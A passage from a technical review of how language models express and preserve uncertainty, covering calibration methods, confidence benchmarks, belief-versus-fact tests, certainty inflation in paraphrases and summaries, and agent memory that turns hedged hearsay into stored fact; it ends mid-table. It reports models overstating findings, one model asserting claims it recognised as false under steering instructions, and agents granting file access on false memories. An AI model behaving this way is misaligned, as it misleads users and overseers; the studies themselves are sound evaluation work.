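Some methods attach a confidence to every sentence of a long answer. Meyer and colleagues mention LoVeC, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to do this. In their own small test, DeepSeek Flash, without such training, wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia articles were enough to confirm or refute 88 of the 100 claims. The model's confidence averaged 92% for the 83 correct claims and 83% for the five false ones, one of which got at least 90%.

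Five errors are too few for a reliable estimate. Such claims are also hard to grade. A second model had marked 20 claims as false, and the researchers overturned 15 of those verdicts by hand.

A model can instead make a doubtful claim less specific until it is confident that the claim is true. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) does this by sampling many answers to a question and grouping those that mean the same. The method starts from the most common answer, adds the answers closest to it in meaning, and has a model write a claim that covers them all.

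In the paper's Brexit example, with counts invented here for illustration, a model asked ten times when Britain left the European Union answers 2020 five times, 2016 three times and 2019 twice. The method adds 2019 before 2016, even though the model gave 2016 more often, because 2019 is next to 2020 and neighbouring years are easier to describe in one claim.

| Answers covered | Share of samples | Claim |
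|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50% | Britain left the EU in 2020. |
| 2019 and 2020 | 70% | Britain left the EU in 2019 or 2020. |
| 2016, 2019 and 2020 | 100% | Britain left the EU between 2016 and 2020. |

The share of samples that support a claim can differ from the probability that the claim is true, so the developer runs the method on questions with known answers and tests statistically which thresholds for that share keep the error rate below a chosen limit. If a 70% threshold passes for a limit of one error in ten and a 50% threshold doesn't, the model should write that Britain left the EU "in 2019 or 2020". This is true, since Britain left in January 2020.

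"Probably in 2020" would have shown which year was most likely, which "in 2019 or 2020" does not. But a program that later deletes hedges would remove "probably" and leave a flat statement, while "in 2019 or 2020" would stay unchanged.

The statistical guarantee applies to the average error rate on questions like those in the calibration set, not to any one date. If all ten of the model's answers had been 2016, there would be no other answers to add, and the output would be "Britain left the EU in 2016".

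The rewriting step can also go wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that the model writing the broader claim often ignored the false answers in the group unless the prompt presented them as the beliefs of an agent that makes mistakes. Developers also have to measure how specific the claims remain, since "Britain left the EU after 1900" is true but useless. Jiang and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a hard set of questions by answering less specifically, so its lower error rate doesn't show that its answers were more helpful.

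The method works better for dates, places and quantities than for yes-or-no questions. A claim broad enough to cover both "drug X lowers relapse" and "drug X doesn't lower relapse" would be uninformative, so it is safer to report what the trial of drug X found.

### How current models score

The best models can now answer many more factual questions than those of a year ago, and some rarely guess when they don't have the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer cancels out a right one and abstaining has no effect. In the benchmark's early results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, got 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability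 benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, on a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong. The remaining 9% or so are abstentions and partial answers, so when the model doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. If each wrong answer subtracted nine points, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, although the model might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty.

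When Carbon and Argon, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, don't get a question right, they give a wrong answer 4% of the time, the lowest rate on the benchmark. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly everything, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 led the benchmark overall but ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers.

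Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a net score of 57 on the benchmark's public questions, about the same as its predecessor, Mythos 5, but the newer model abstained less and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On the benchmark's first version, Artificial Analysis gave 43 to Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with more safeguards, so scores from different set-ups aren't comparable.

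Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than recent Claude models to write claims it recognised as false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when its instructions steered it towards them. Developers should therefore test a model's stated confidence with the instructions it will be given in deployment.

The confidence percentages that many of the strongest models state are unreliable. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. No model abstained, though the test gave no credit for abstaining. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models judged whether texts contained false or unsupported claims, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 16 and 18 percentage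 points.

Not every model is overconfident. On the multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Two models beat the human tester. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, which is worse than it would have got by always stating 50% confidence. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models weren't always better than older ones.

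The largest gap appeared in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its stated chance of success averaged 62%, but it settled about 10% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 10% every time would have given a better score of about 0.09.

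Settling a tenth of a list of open conjectures is a remarkable result, and the way the model chose the list probably made its calibration look worse. A model that picks the problems on which its confidence is highest will tend to pick those on which its confidence is too high. The same bias would affect a pipeline that kept only the claims a model stated with high confidence and marked them as settled.

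## Testing whether models keep tentative wording when they read and rewrite

The abstract says that drug X "may lower relapse", and a model can lose that "may" in two ways. It can misread the sentence, for example by treating someone's belief as a statement of fact. It can also read the sentence correctly but drop the hedge when paraphrasing or summarising.

### Belief, knowledge and fact

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models separate what a person believes from what is true. It puts 1,000 statements, half true and half false, into 13 question templates. The model answers "yes", "no" or "undeterminable". These are five of the templates and their accepted answers, where p is the statement:

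| Question | If p is true | If p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | Yes | No or undeterminable |
| I know that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No fixed answer |
| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No or undeterminable |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
| Mary believes that p. Does Mary believe that p? | Yes | Yes |

The last two questions are about a person's state of mind, so the answer is "yes" even if p is false. The second question has no fixed answer when p is false, because nobody can know something false and so the question's premise is wrong.

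The published study (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2025) covered 24 models. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives its main results. Models released before GPT-4o in May 2024 correctly judged 71.5% of false statements, and later models 91.5%. Models improved much less on the first-person belief question. Older models were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and newer models were still 34.3% less likely. When the belief was someone else's, the drop in accuracy for false beliefs was 15.5% in older models and 1.6% in newer ones.

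James Zou, who led the study with Mirac Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what percentage they believe humans use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth but doesn't say what the user believes. Zou adds that reasoning models had similar problems.

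What ChatGPT says here about brains is correct, but it doesn't answer the question asked. Any program that records who claimed what, such as the converter in Bengio and colleagues' proposal, needs to avoid this mistake because the record has to be correct even when the claim is false. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify…*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School recommends that a system first register the belief and then, if appropriate, check the fact.

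Models can represent false beliefs in other settings. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a harder test in which one character has a false belief about a colour and a second character knows the truth. The model has to say what the second character thinks the first believes. Instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters or more passed, and frontier models made no errors. The first-person failures therefore probably don't come from a general inability to separate belief from fact.

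### How the phrasing of a belief changes the answer

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on 18 ways of stating a belief in KaBLE's first-person question. They measured the gap between accuracy on true claims and on false ones. With "believe", the original benchmark's wording, the gap was 28 percentage points. It was 50 points with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain", so it doesn't simply grow with how sure the user sounds.

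With "seriously doubt", the gap reversed to −14 points, likely because a model that checks the claim finds it true and then denies that the user doubts it.

In the five largest models, the user's stated confidence had little effect on accuracy until it reached 100%. Accuracy stayed at 73% or more, and usually above 90%, when the user was 0 to 80% confident. At 100%, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points. The smaller models already had trouble at 80%, where average accuracy on false claims across all ten models was only 57%.

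Nguyen and Salim attribute the errors to *task confusion*, in which the model checks whether the claim is true instead of confirming what the user believes. In 43% of the responses whose written reasoning was sampled, the model mainly checked the claim. On false claims, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added instructions that required, permitted or forbade it. The table gives accuracy on false claims.

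| Wording | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

One added instruction removed much of the problem, so the models can often do the task. But it could also stop a model from correcting a user who would want to know about a mistake. A program can avoid this by recording the belief in one step and checking the claim in another.

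An attempt to fix the problem inside the models was less successful. Nguyen and Salim reduced the model's attention to the claim while it answers. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and hardly affected its ability to judge the claims themselves, but the other nine models showed little or no consistent improvement.

The weakness persists in some recent open models, such as Qwen 3.5, which dates from 2026. The published tests didn't include closed frontier models, so they don't show whether GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 has it.

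### When a model accepts what it reads

A model also has to decide how much a user's claim should change its own answer. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026), the researchers took 3,462 facts, replaced each right answer with a wrong one, and worded the resulting false claim in 19 ways. The model read, for example, "London is the capital of France" and then answered two questions, whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. It counted as following the text only if it said "no" to Paris and "yes" to London. The *context-following rate* is

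C / (C + M),

where C is the number of times the model followed the text and M the number of times it kept to what it had learned in training. The analysis covered 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and included only facts that the model had answered correctly without the false claim.

Weak wording such as "might be" ranked among the least persuasive, along with questions, counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes…"). Appeals to authority, such as "According to the World Factbook", ranked among the most persuasive. A careful reader would treat these claims the same way. But commands such as "Remember that…", formal language and a tone suited to small children were also unusually persuasive, although they add no evidence.

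Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally followed the false claims less, but the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1% more than its base version. The persuasiveness results are average ranks across models, so they don't show how much less "might be" would persuade a given model than a plain statement would. All the claims contradicted something the model had already learned. A model with no other information about drug X has nothing to counter an overclaim, so the wording may matter more.

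Hedges can also affect whether a model recognises a false claim. In *On Fact and Frequency*, Van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) took climate claims that three small, older models had correctly called false and reworded them as uncertain. The models stopped calling them false in about 25% of cases, and in about half when the rewording used phrases such as "It is believed that…".

Van de Sande and colleagues don't treat these changes as errors, because "Some people believe the earth is flat" is a true sentence. But a fact-checking program that returns one verdict per sentence doesn't show whether the verdict is on the claim that some people hold this belief or the claim that the earth is flat. It should check the two claims separately, as a status record does.

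### How to measure certainty distortion

A model that reads a hedge correctly may not keep it in a rewrite. To measure certainty distortion, Belem and colleagues first tried existing classifiers that score each text's certainty separately. These detected lost certainty well but often missed gains. One gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. Almost any ordinary scientific sentence already scored near the top.

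They therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the source with the rewrite. The texts are labelled "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which is the source. The judge writes out what makes each text sound certain, then chooses one of five verdicts: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B, or clearly B. Models can favour a text because of its position, so the judge then compares the pair again in the opposite order.

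Each verdict gets a score from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to +2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain). If the judge finds the same text more certain in both orders, the pair gets the score of the weaker verdict. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the pair counts as a tie. For example, suppose the source says "drug X may lower relapse" and the rewrite says "drug X lowers relapse". If the judge finds the rewrite clearly more certain in one order (+2) and slightly more certain in the other (+1), the pair gets +1.

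The distortion rate is the share of pairs with a score other than zero:

distortion rate = (pairs above 0 + pairs below 0) / all pairs.

The rate gives a slight change the same weight as a lost "may", so Belem and colleagues also report increases and decreases separately.

To validate the judge, they recruited 138 people and kept the answers of the 129 who passed the quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. Agreement between annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The judge's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical annotator's correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one annotator for estimating rates over many texts. But with agreement this low, neither the judge nor a single person can reliably assess one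 sentence.

### How often rewriting changes certainty

Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased sentences of both kinds. They also rewrote findings for *The New York Times* and simplified X-ray sentences for patients. The table gives the distortion rates. In the last two columns, a ratio above 1 means a model raised certainty more often than it lowered it.

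| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | X-rays: paraphrase | X-rays: simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
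| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Every model changed a finding's certainty more than a third of the time, even when asked only to paraphrase it. The models did worse when rewriting findings as news, partly because Claude and Gemini adopted phrases from science journalism such as "Scientists have discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' first-person voice ("We find") and their verbs.

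Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, especially in tentative sentences. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences, but lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones.

A model might drop a hedge because it has learned elsewhere that the claim is now well established. Belem and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly each model supported or opposed the claims, and found no meaningful relationship between this and the changes in certainty.

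Larger models still changed how certain claims sounded. When rewriting news, Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 55.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 69.5% and GPT-5.4 in 46.1%. The direction of the change varied by model. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in 31.0% of cases and raised it in 15.1%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash raised it in 49.9% and lowered it in 19.6%. A developer therefore has to measure the direction for each model before correcting for it.

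Repeated paraphrasing made the X-ray sentences steadily more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it lowered changed little. Systems that rewrite their own notes could have the same problem. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many epistemic markers per 100 words as the scientific findings, so the models had more hedges to drop, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the difference.

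When models rewrote whole documents, they changed the certainty of claims less often, but a larger share of the changes raised it. In paraphrases and summaries of 500 abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. These figures are less reliable because a model also had to match each claim with its counterpart in the rewrite, and the researchers haven't validated that step against human judgements.

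### Prompts and decoding settings

Belem and colleagues then added three instructions to the prompts for scientific findings, telling models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together, these instructions lowered the average distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. With the first two, models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Only the third made increases and decreases roughly equal.

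When given all three instructions, models raised certainty in 19.4% of paraphrases and lowered it in 20.7%. A pipeline that measured only the average shift might find almost none, even though the certainty had changed in two in five paraphrases. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the certainty, or training models on rewrites that preserve it.

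The main experiments used random sampling. With *greedy decoding*, where the model always takes the most probable next token, distortion rose by 9 to 20% across the models. Most of the additional changes increased certainty, so a setting that makes output more repeatable can also make it more overconfident.

### Summaries that claim too much

A model can keep "may" and still overstate a finding. "Drug X may lower relapse" preserves the abstract's hedge but leaves out "In a trial of 60 patients", so readers can't tell how thin the evidence is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three signs that a summary claims more than its source:

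- a *generic*, which describes a whole category without saying how many, such as "Patients benefit from drug X"
- the present tense for a result that the source gives in the past, such as "lowers" for "lowered"
- a recommendation where the source only describes a result, such as "Doctors should consider drug X".

In one case, an abstract reported that a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in the patients studied. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

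Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one such generalisation. The table shows how many of the models' summaries did, with a simple request and with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy had the opposite effect on most models, including two older GPT models. Belem and colleagues' prompt did better, possibly because it named the property to preserve, whereas "inaccuracies" doesn't make clear whether a broader claim counts as one. Neither study compared the two instructions directly.

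The two studies' findings on randomness also conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more distortion with greedy decoding, which is in principle the same as temperature 0. But the studies used different models and measured different things, and a summary can become narrower in scope while sounding more certain. Developers should test both scope and certainty before choosing a temperature.

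Newer models did worse in most families. With the simple request, the rate rose from 51% for Llama 2 to 89% for Llama 3.3. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, at 41% compared with 50% for GPT-4 Turbo. All of these models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the 2026 results on certainty show that later models still alter the strength of claims.

Claims broader than their source aren't always wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source and didn't assess whether other research supported the generalisation. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and models interpret such generalisations, and notes that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus. That could justify generalising about a settled claim, but a user who asks for a summary of one paper needs to know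 what that paper found.

### Comparison with human writers

People also inflate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of scientific findings became stronger as they passed through press releases and the media. By their own measure, certainty differed from the source in 23.9% of human-written news versions of the findings in their test, compared with 44 to 75% of the models' news rewrites. This measure counts changes in either direction, so the 23.9% can't be combined with the earlier 30%, which counts only inflation. The comparison with models is also rough because journalists may have had information beyond the one sentence that the models received.

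Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison is better matched, because people and models summarised the same 100 medical articles. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for doctors. These summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones. Specialists are a high standard, though. A hospital's press office, which wants attention for its results, might do no better than the models.

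The difference between human and model writing is also becoming harder to measure. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. Models may have removed hedges from researchers' drafts, but the counts alone can't show this. If models did remove them, some source texts have lost hedges before anyone asks a model to summarise them.

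### What the judge can miss

Belem and colleagues tested an earlier version of their judge on sentences they had made more certain, less certain or equally certain. Out of 100 pairs of each kind, it detected 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases. Of the pairs meant to be equally certain, it called 62 ties, gave inconsistent answers on 25, and found an increase in 9 and a decrease in 4.

If the final judge makes similar mistakes, it would report distortion in about 13% of rewrites that preserved certainty. GPT-5.4 nano's simplified X-ray sentences had roughly that rate, so the model may have changed their certainty very little. Errors at that rate can't explain distortion rates of 40 to 75%. Some of the 13 pairs may also have really differed in certainty, since the researchers agreed poorly with each other when they rated similar pairs.

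The order of the texts also affected the judge's verdicts. On the news task, the two orders produced conflicting verdicts for 10 to 18% of pairs, depending on which model wrote the texts. A stronger model reviewed the conflicting verdicts from the scientific tasks and labeled half of them ties, but it couldn't resolve about a third.

Some consistent verdicts also look wrong. One X-ray report said that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and the rewrite said it was difficult to tell from the scan whether there was any. The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, although both sentences leave the question open. The judge also belongs to the same model family as some of the models it assessed. An older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order, so the judge is less likely to be favouring some of them over others. That comparison doesn't test whether the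 judge favours GPT models over Claude or Gemini.

The measure also counts every change in certainty as a distortion, even if later evidence has settled the question and made the stronger wording accurate. A developer with records of each claim's status could count increases in certainty for provisional claims separately from decreases for settled ones, and have people check a sample of each. For drug X, a simple program could also check whether the rewrite keeps both "may" and "60 patients". It would wrongly reject a version that says "might" or "sixty people", but a person could review those rejections with little effort.

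## Passing claims on to memory, other agents and readers

An agent's memory system rewrites what the agent reads, and the agent may act on the new version months later without seeing the original. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading records. One bad entry can affect many later decisions, and those decisions determine what the agent writes next.

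### How a remark becomes a stored fact

*Beyond Downstream QA* (Toma, de Kernier and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that most memory systems share. A model extracts short statements from a conversation or document. The software turns each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the embedding to find similar stored facts. A model then decides whether the statement creates a new fact, or reinforces, updates or contradicts an old one. If the old fact needs updating, a model rewrites it to include the new statement.

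Suppose a user tells an assistant, "My doctor says drug X may lower relapse, and I might start it in June." The extractor writes short facts that a later program can rely on, so it may store "Drug X lowers relapse" and "The user takes drug X". The first entry omits the doctor and the "may", and the second records a plan as something already happening. Later steps compare these entries with other stored facts, so they are unlikely to restore what the extractor dropped.

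Repetition can then make the entry look stronger. In the system that Toma and colleagues tested, each reinforcing statement adds 0.1 to a fact's confidence, up to 1. A claim stored at 0.5 would reach 1 after the system read five of the forty pages that copy the hospital's announcement.

The team ran this system on 30 invented histories of changing facts. It chose the right operation only about 20% of the time, and it altered 22% of the facts that it should only have reinforced. The team then tested the system with questions whose answers depended on the memory. The test results agreed with the accuracy of the stored facts only slightly more often than chance, so developers need to inspect the stored entries directly.

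In *AgentMemGate*, Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari (2026) tested how two memory products, Mem0 and Graphiti, handle plans like the one about June. They gave both products 147 invented conversations and asked for the user's current situation after each session. Of the plans that users later abandoned or never resolved, Mem0 presented 35.2% as current fact and Graphiti 27.3%. Mem0 still answered 78.9% of the final questions correctly. A user can correct an entry by later saying what happened, but by then the agent may already have acted on the error.

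### Losing the speaker and losing the hedge

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two products, Mem0 and LangMem, casual messages saying that a colleague had become an administrator. Both products stored the claim as fact every time and left out who said it, while a control that saved messages verbatim always kept the speaker. But the messages contained no hedge words, so this result shows only that the products dropped the speaker.

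There is less evidence on real hedges, and it is more mixed. Kwon also tested a third product, Zep, with claims about twelve invented people. Zep never stored "probably an admin" as a flat fact, but it stored "rumor has it" claims as flat facts in 11 of 12 cases. Kwon's *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a program that checks stored entries against their sources for lost hedges and speakers. It flagged five of eight entries that Mem0 had written from hedged hearsay. The true number could be higher or lower, because about a quarter of the program's flags on real output are false alarms and its word lists miss many hedges.

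*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested whether memories keep the difference between what a user said and what someone else said. It combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models and tested each of the 49 combinations on 350 histories. In each history, a claim came from a source that didn't entitle the agent to act on it, such as a third party's report of where the user lives. In 48 combinations, the agent stored some of these claims as if it could act on them.

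The error occurred in 48 of 49 combinations but affected a much smaller share of the claims. On average, the models stored 17.8% of the claims without the necessary limits and 8.2% with them, and left out the rest. About two thirds of the stored claims had therefore lost their status. The one combination without this error stored none of the 350 claims. Zhan and colleagues adapted several of the instructions from memory products but didn't run the products themselves, which may behave differently.

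### What agents do with the wording

Kwon tested which wording agents respond to by putting a false memory directly into the prompt of an agent that controls access to files. The agent could grant a request, deny it or pass it to a person. The memory listed an employee as an administrator, although she had only the lowest level of access. The table shows how often each model wrongly granted access.

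| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, credited to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat, falsely credited to an official record | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
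| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% comes from the mix of requests in the test, so it isn't a separate measurement for each model. Naming a user as the source made a clear difference only for Haiku, while hedges prevented many or all of the wrong grants. In a second task, approving expenses, the source again made no difference to unhedged claims, but the hedge "probably" had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen.

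Some hedges barely worked. Four of the five models granted access as often with "reportedly" as with a flat statement. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt when they explained these decisions. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases but still granted access. GPT-5.4, the strongest model that Kwon tested, wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the memory was worded as hearsay, so newer models may do better than the table suggests.

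Storing messages verbatim helped only Sonnet, which made no wrong grants when it read the original message. The other four models granted access as often as before. A memory system can preserve a message's wording without ensuring that the agent takes it into account.

The effect of putting an "unverified" tag beside a flat claim varied by model. In another version of the access test, the tag cut the rate of wrong grants from 77% to 18% for Sonnet and to 33% for Haiku, but only to 71% for Llama, and it didn't change the rate for GPT-4o mini or Qwen. The tag also led to unnecessary referrals. When the memory was correct, Haiku passed 74% of the tagged requests to a person although it could have decided them itself.

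A stronger warning, that the memory must not be trusted, stopped all the wrong grants in this test, but it also stopped every model from granting any request when the memory was correct. Agents that respond this way avoid mistakes only by not using their memory.

### When a second source helps

Kwon then gave three of the models access to a staff directory that listed the correct access levels. They decided every request correctly without passing any to a person. They also granted legitimate requests when the memory and the directory agreed. The agents followed the directory even when the memory was a flat statement, so the stronger warning about memory wasn't needed.

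The result is strong but applies to a narrow case. The scenarios were artificial, each model made only 30 decisions in the main comparison, and the directory was always right. If the directory had copied its entry from the agent's memory, it would have confirmed the mistake.

*When Not to Write Memory* (2026) similarly argues that repeated observations by agents aren't independent votes. In internal tests, its system for controlling what enters memory wrongly promoted claims to fact less often. But when people outside the project judged the results, automatic promotion was still unreliable where the evidence came from noisy records of agents' work.

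A second source also helps guard against outdated facts. In some of Kwon's test conversations, the employee really had become an administrator but later lost the role. When the conversation mentioned the change, Mem0 and LangMem corrected their entries and the agent made no mistakes. When it didn't, both products kept the old role, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Kwon argues that keeping the tentative wording of the original remark would prevent this kind of error. Keeping that wording offers little protection against deliberate misuse, though, since anyone who can write to the memory can phrase a false claim confidently.

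### Keeping the doubt when writing to memory

The simplest remedy is to change the extractor's instructions. Kwon told the extractor to keep each claim's hedges and speaker, and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled one. This lowered wrong grants based on hedged hearsay from 45% to 10%. Confident statements stayed confident, so the agent could still act on them.

Zhan and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale. When they required the models to store the claim, it lost its limits in 55.8% of cases. The rate fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to record the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement by the user. The models stored nearly the same number of claims in both conditions, so the lower rate didn't come from leaving claims out.

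The format of the entry matters too when space is short. Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) compares two ways of recording the same doubt, in brackets after the claim or in labelled fields such as

- Source: one trial of 60 patients
- Certainty: hedged.

A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words. Across 60 claims, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt from 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones. Sonnet 4.5 kept it from 56.1% and 40.8%. A preregistered repeat on Haiku with 60 new claims gave almost the same difference. Adding neutral text to make the bracketed note longer didn't help preserve the doubt.

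The labelled format did worst where sources disagreed, because it had only one field for the source. If one trial finds that drug X works and another finds no benefit, both have to fit into one phrase in the "Source" field. A store could keep two records instead, although Kwon didn't test this.

These results suggest that neither a label nor a hedge is enough alone. A labelled field is more likely than a hedge to survive compression, but an agent may ignore a label beside a claim worded as certain. A sensible design would store the labelled field and also word the claim tentatively when passing it to the agent, as in "One trial of 60 patients suggests that drug X may lower relapse".

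AgentMemGate keeps plans out of the main store until a later statement confirms them. A model classifies each extracted statement as a speculation, a completed event, a correction or something else. AgentMemGate stores each speculation separately, with one condition that would confirm the plan and one that would cancel it. For the user who might start drug X in June, "I started it on Monday" would move the entry into the main store, and "We decided against it" would delete it.

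Without the gate, an extractor that recorded values literally stored 87.5% of the unfulfilled plans in 60 test conversations as current facts while they were pending. With the gate, it stored none, and accuracy on questions about the user rose from 65% to 95%. A more cautious extractor, which recorded plans as plans, made this mistake in 2.5% of cases even without the gate, so good extraction prevented most of the errors in this simple set.

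On the harder set of 147 conversations, between 3.4% and 5.7% of unfulfilled plans still got through the gate. Sharma and colleagues found that many realistic plans matched none of the fields in the user's profile, such as "home city", and so never reached the gate. The gate is also designed for events that a user can confirm in a later conversation, but a user can't settle whether drug X works that way.

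### Storing several hypotheses

A memory can also keep competing explanations until the evidence favours one. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an agent whose requests to an online service time out. Most systems would store "the service has failed", so the agent would stop using the service and never make the request that could prove the entry wrong. Their system, BeliefMem, also stores the possibility that the service is temporarily limiting requests, and gives each explanation a value between 0 and 1.

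A new explanation starts between 0.7 and 0.9. When further evidence supports it, the new value is

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), 0.99),

where p is the old value and d is the strength of the evidence, as estimated by a language model. If evidence supports a competing explanation, the old one drops to 0.25. The table works through an entry for drug X with invented evidence strengths, assuming that the system treats "may lower" and "lowers" as the same conclusion.

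| New evidence | Strength | "Lowers relapse" | "Doesn't lower relapse" |
|---|---|---|---|
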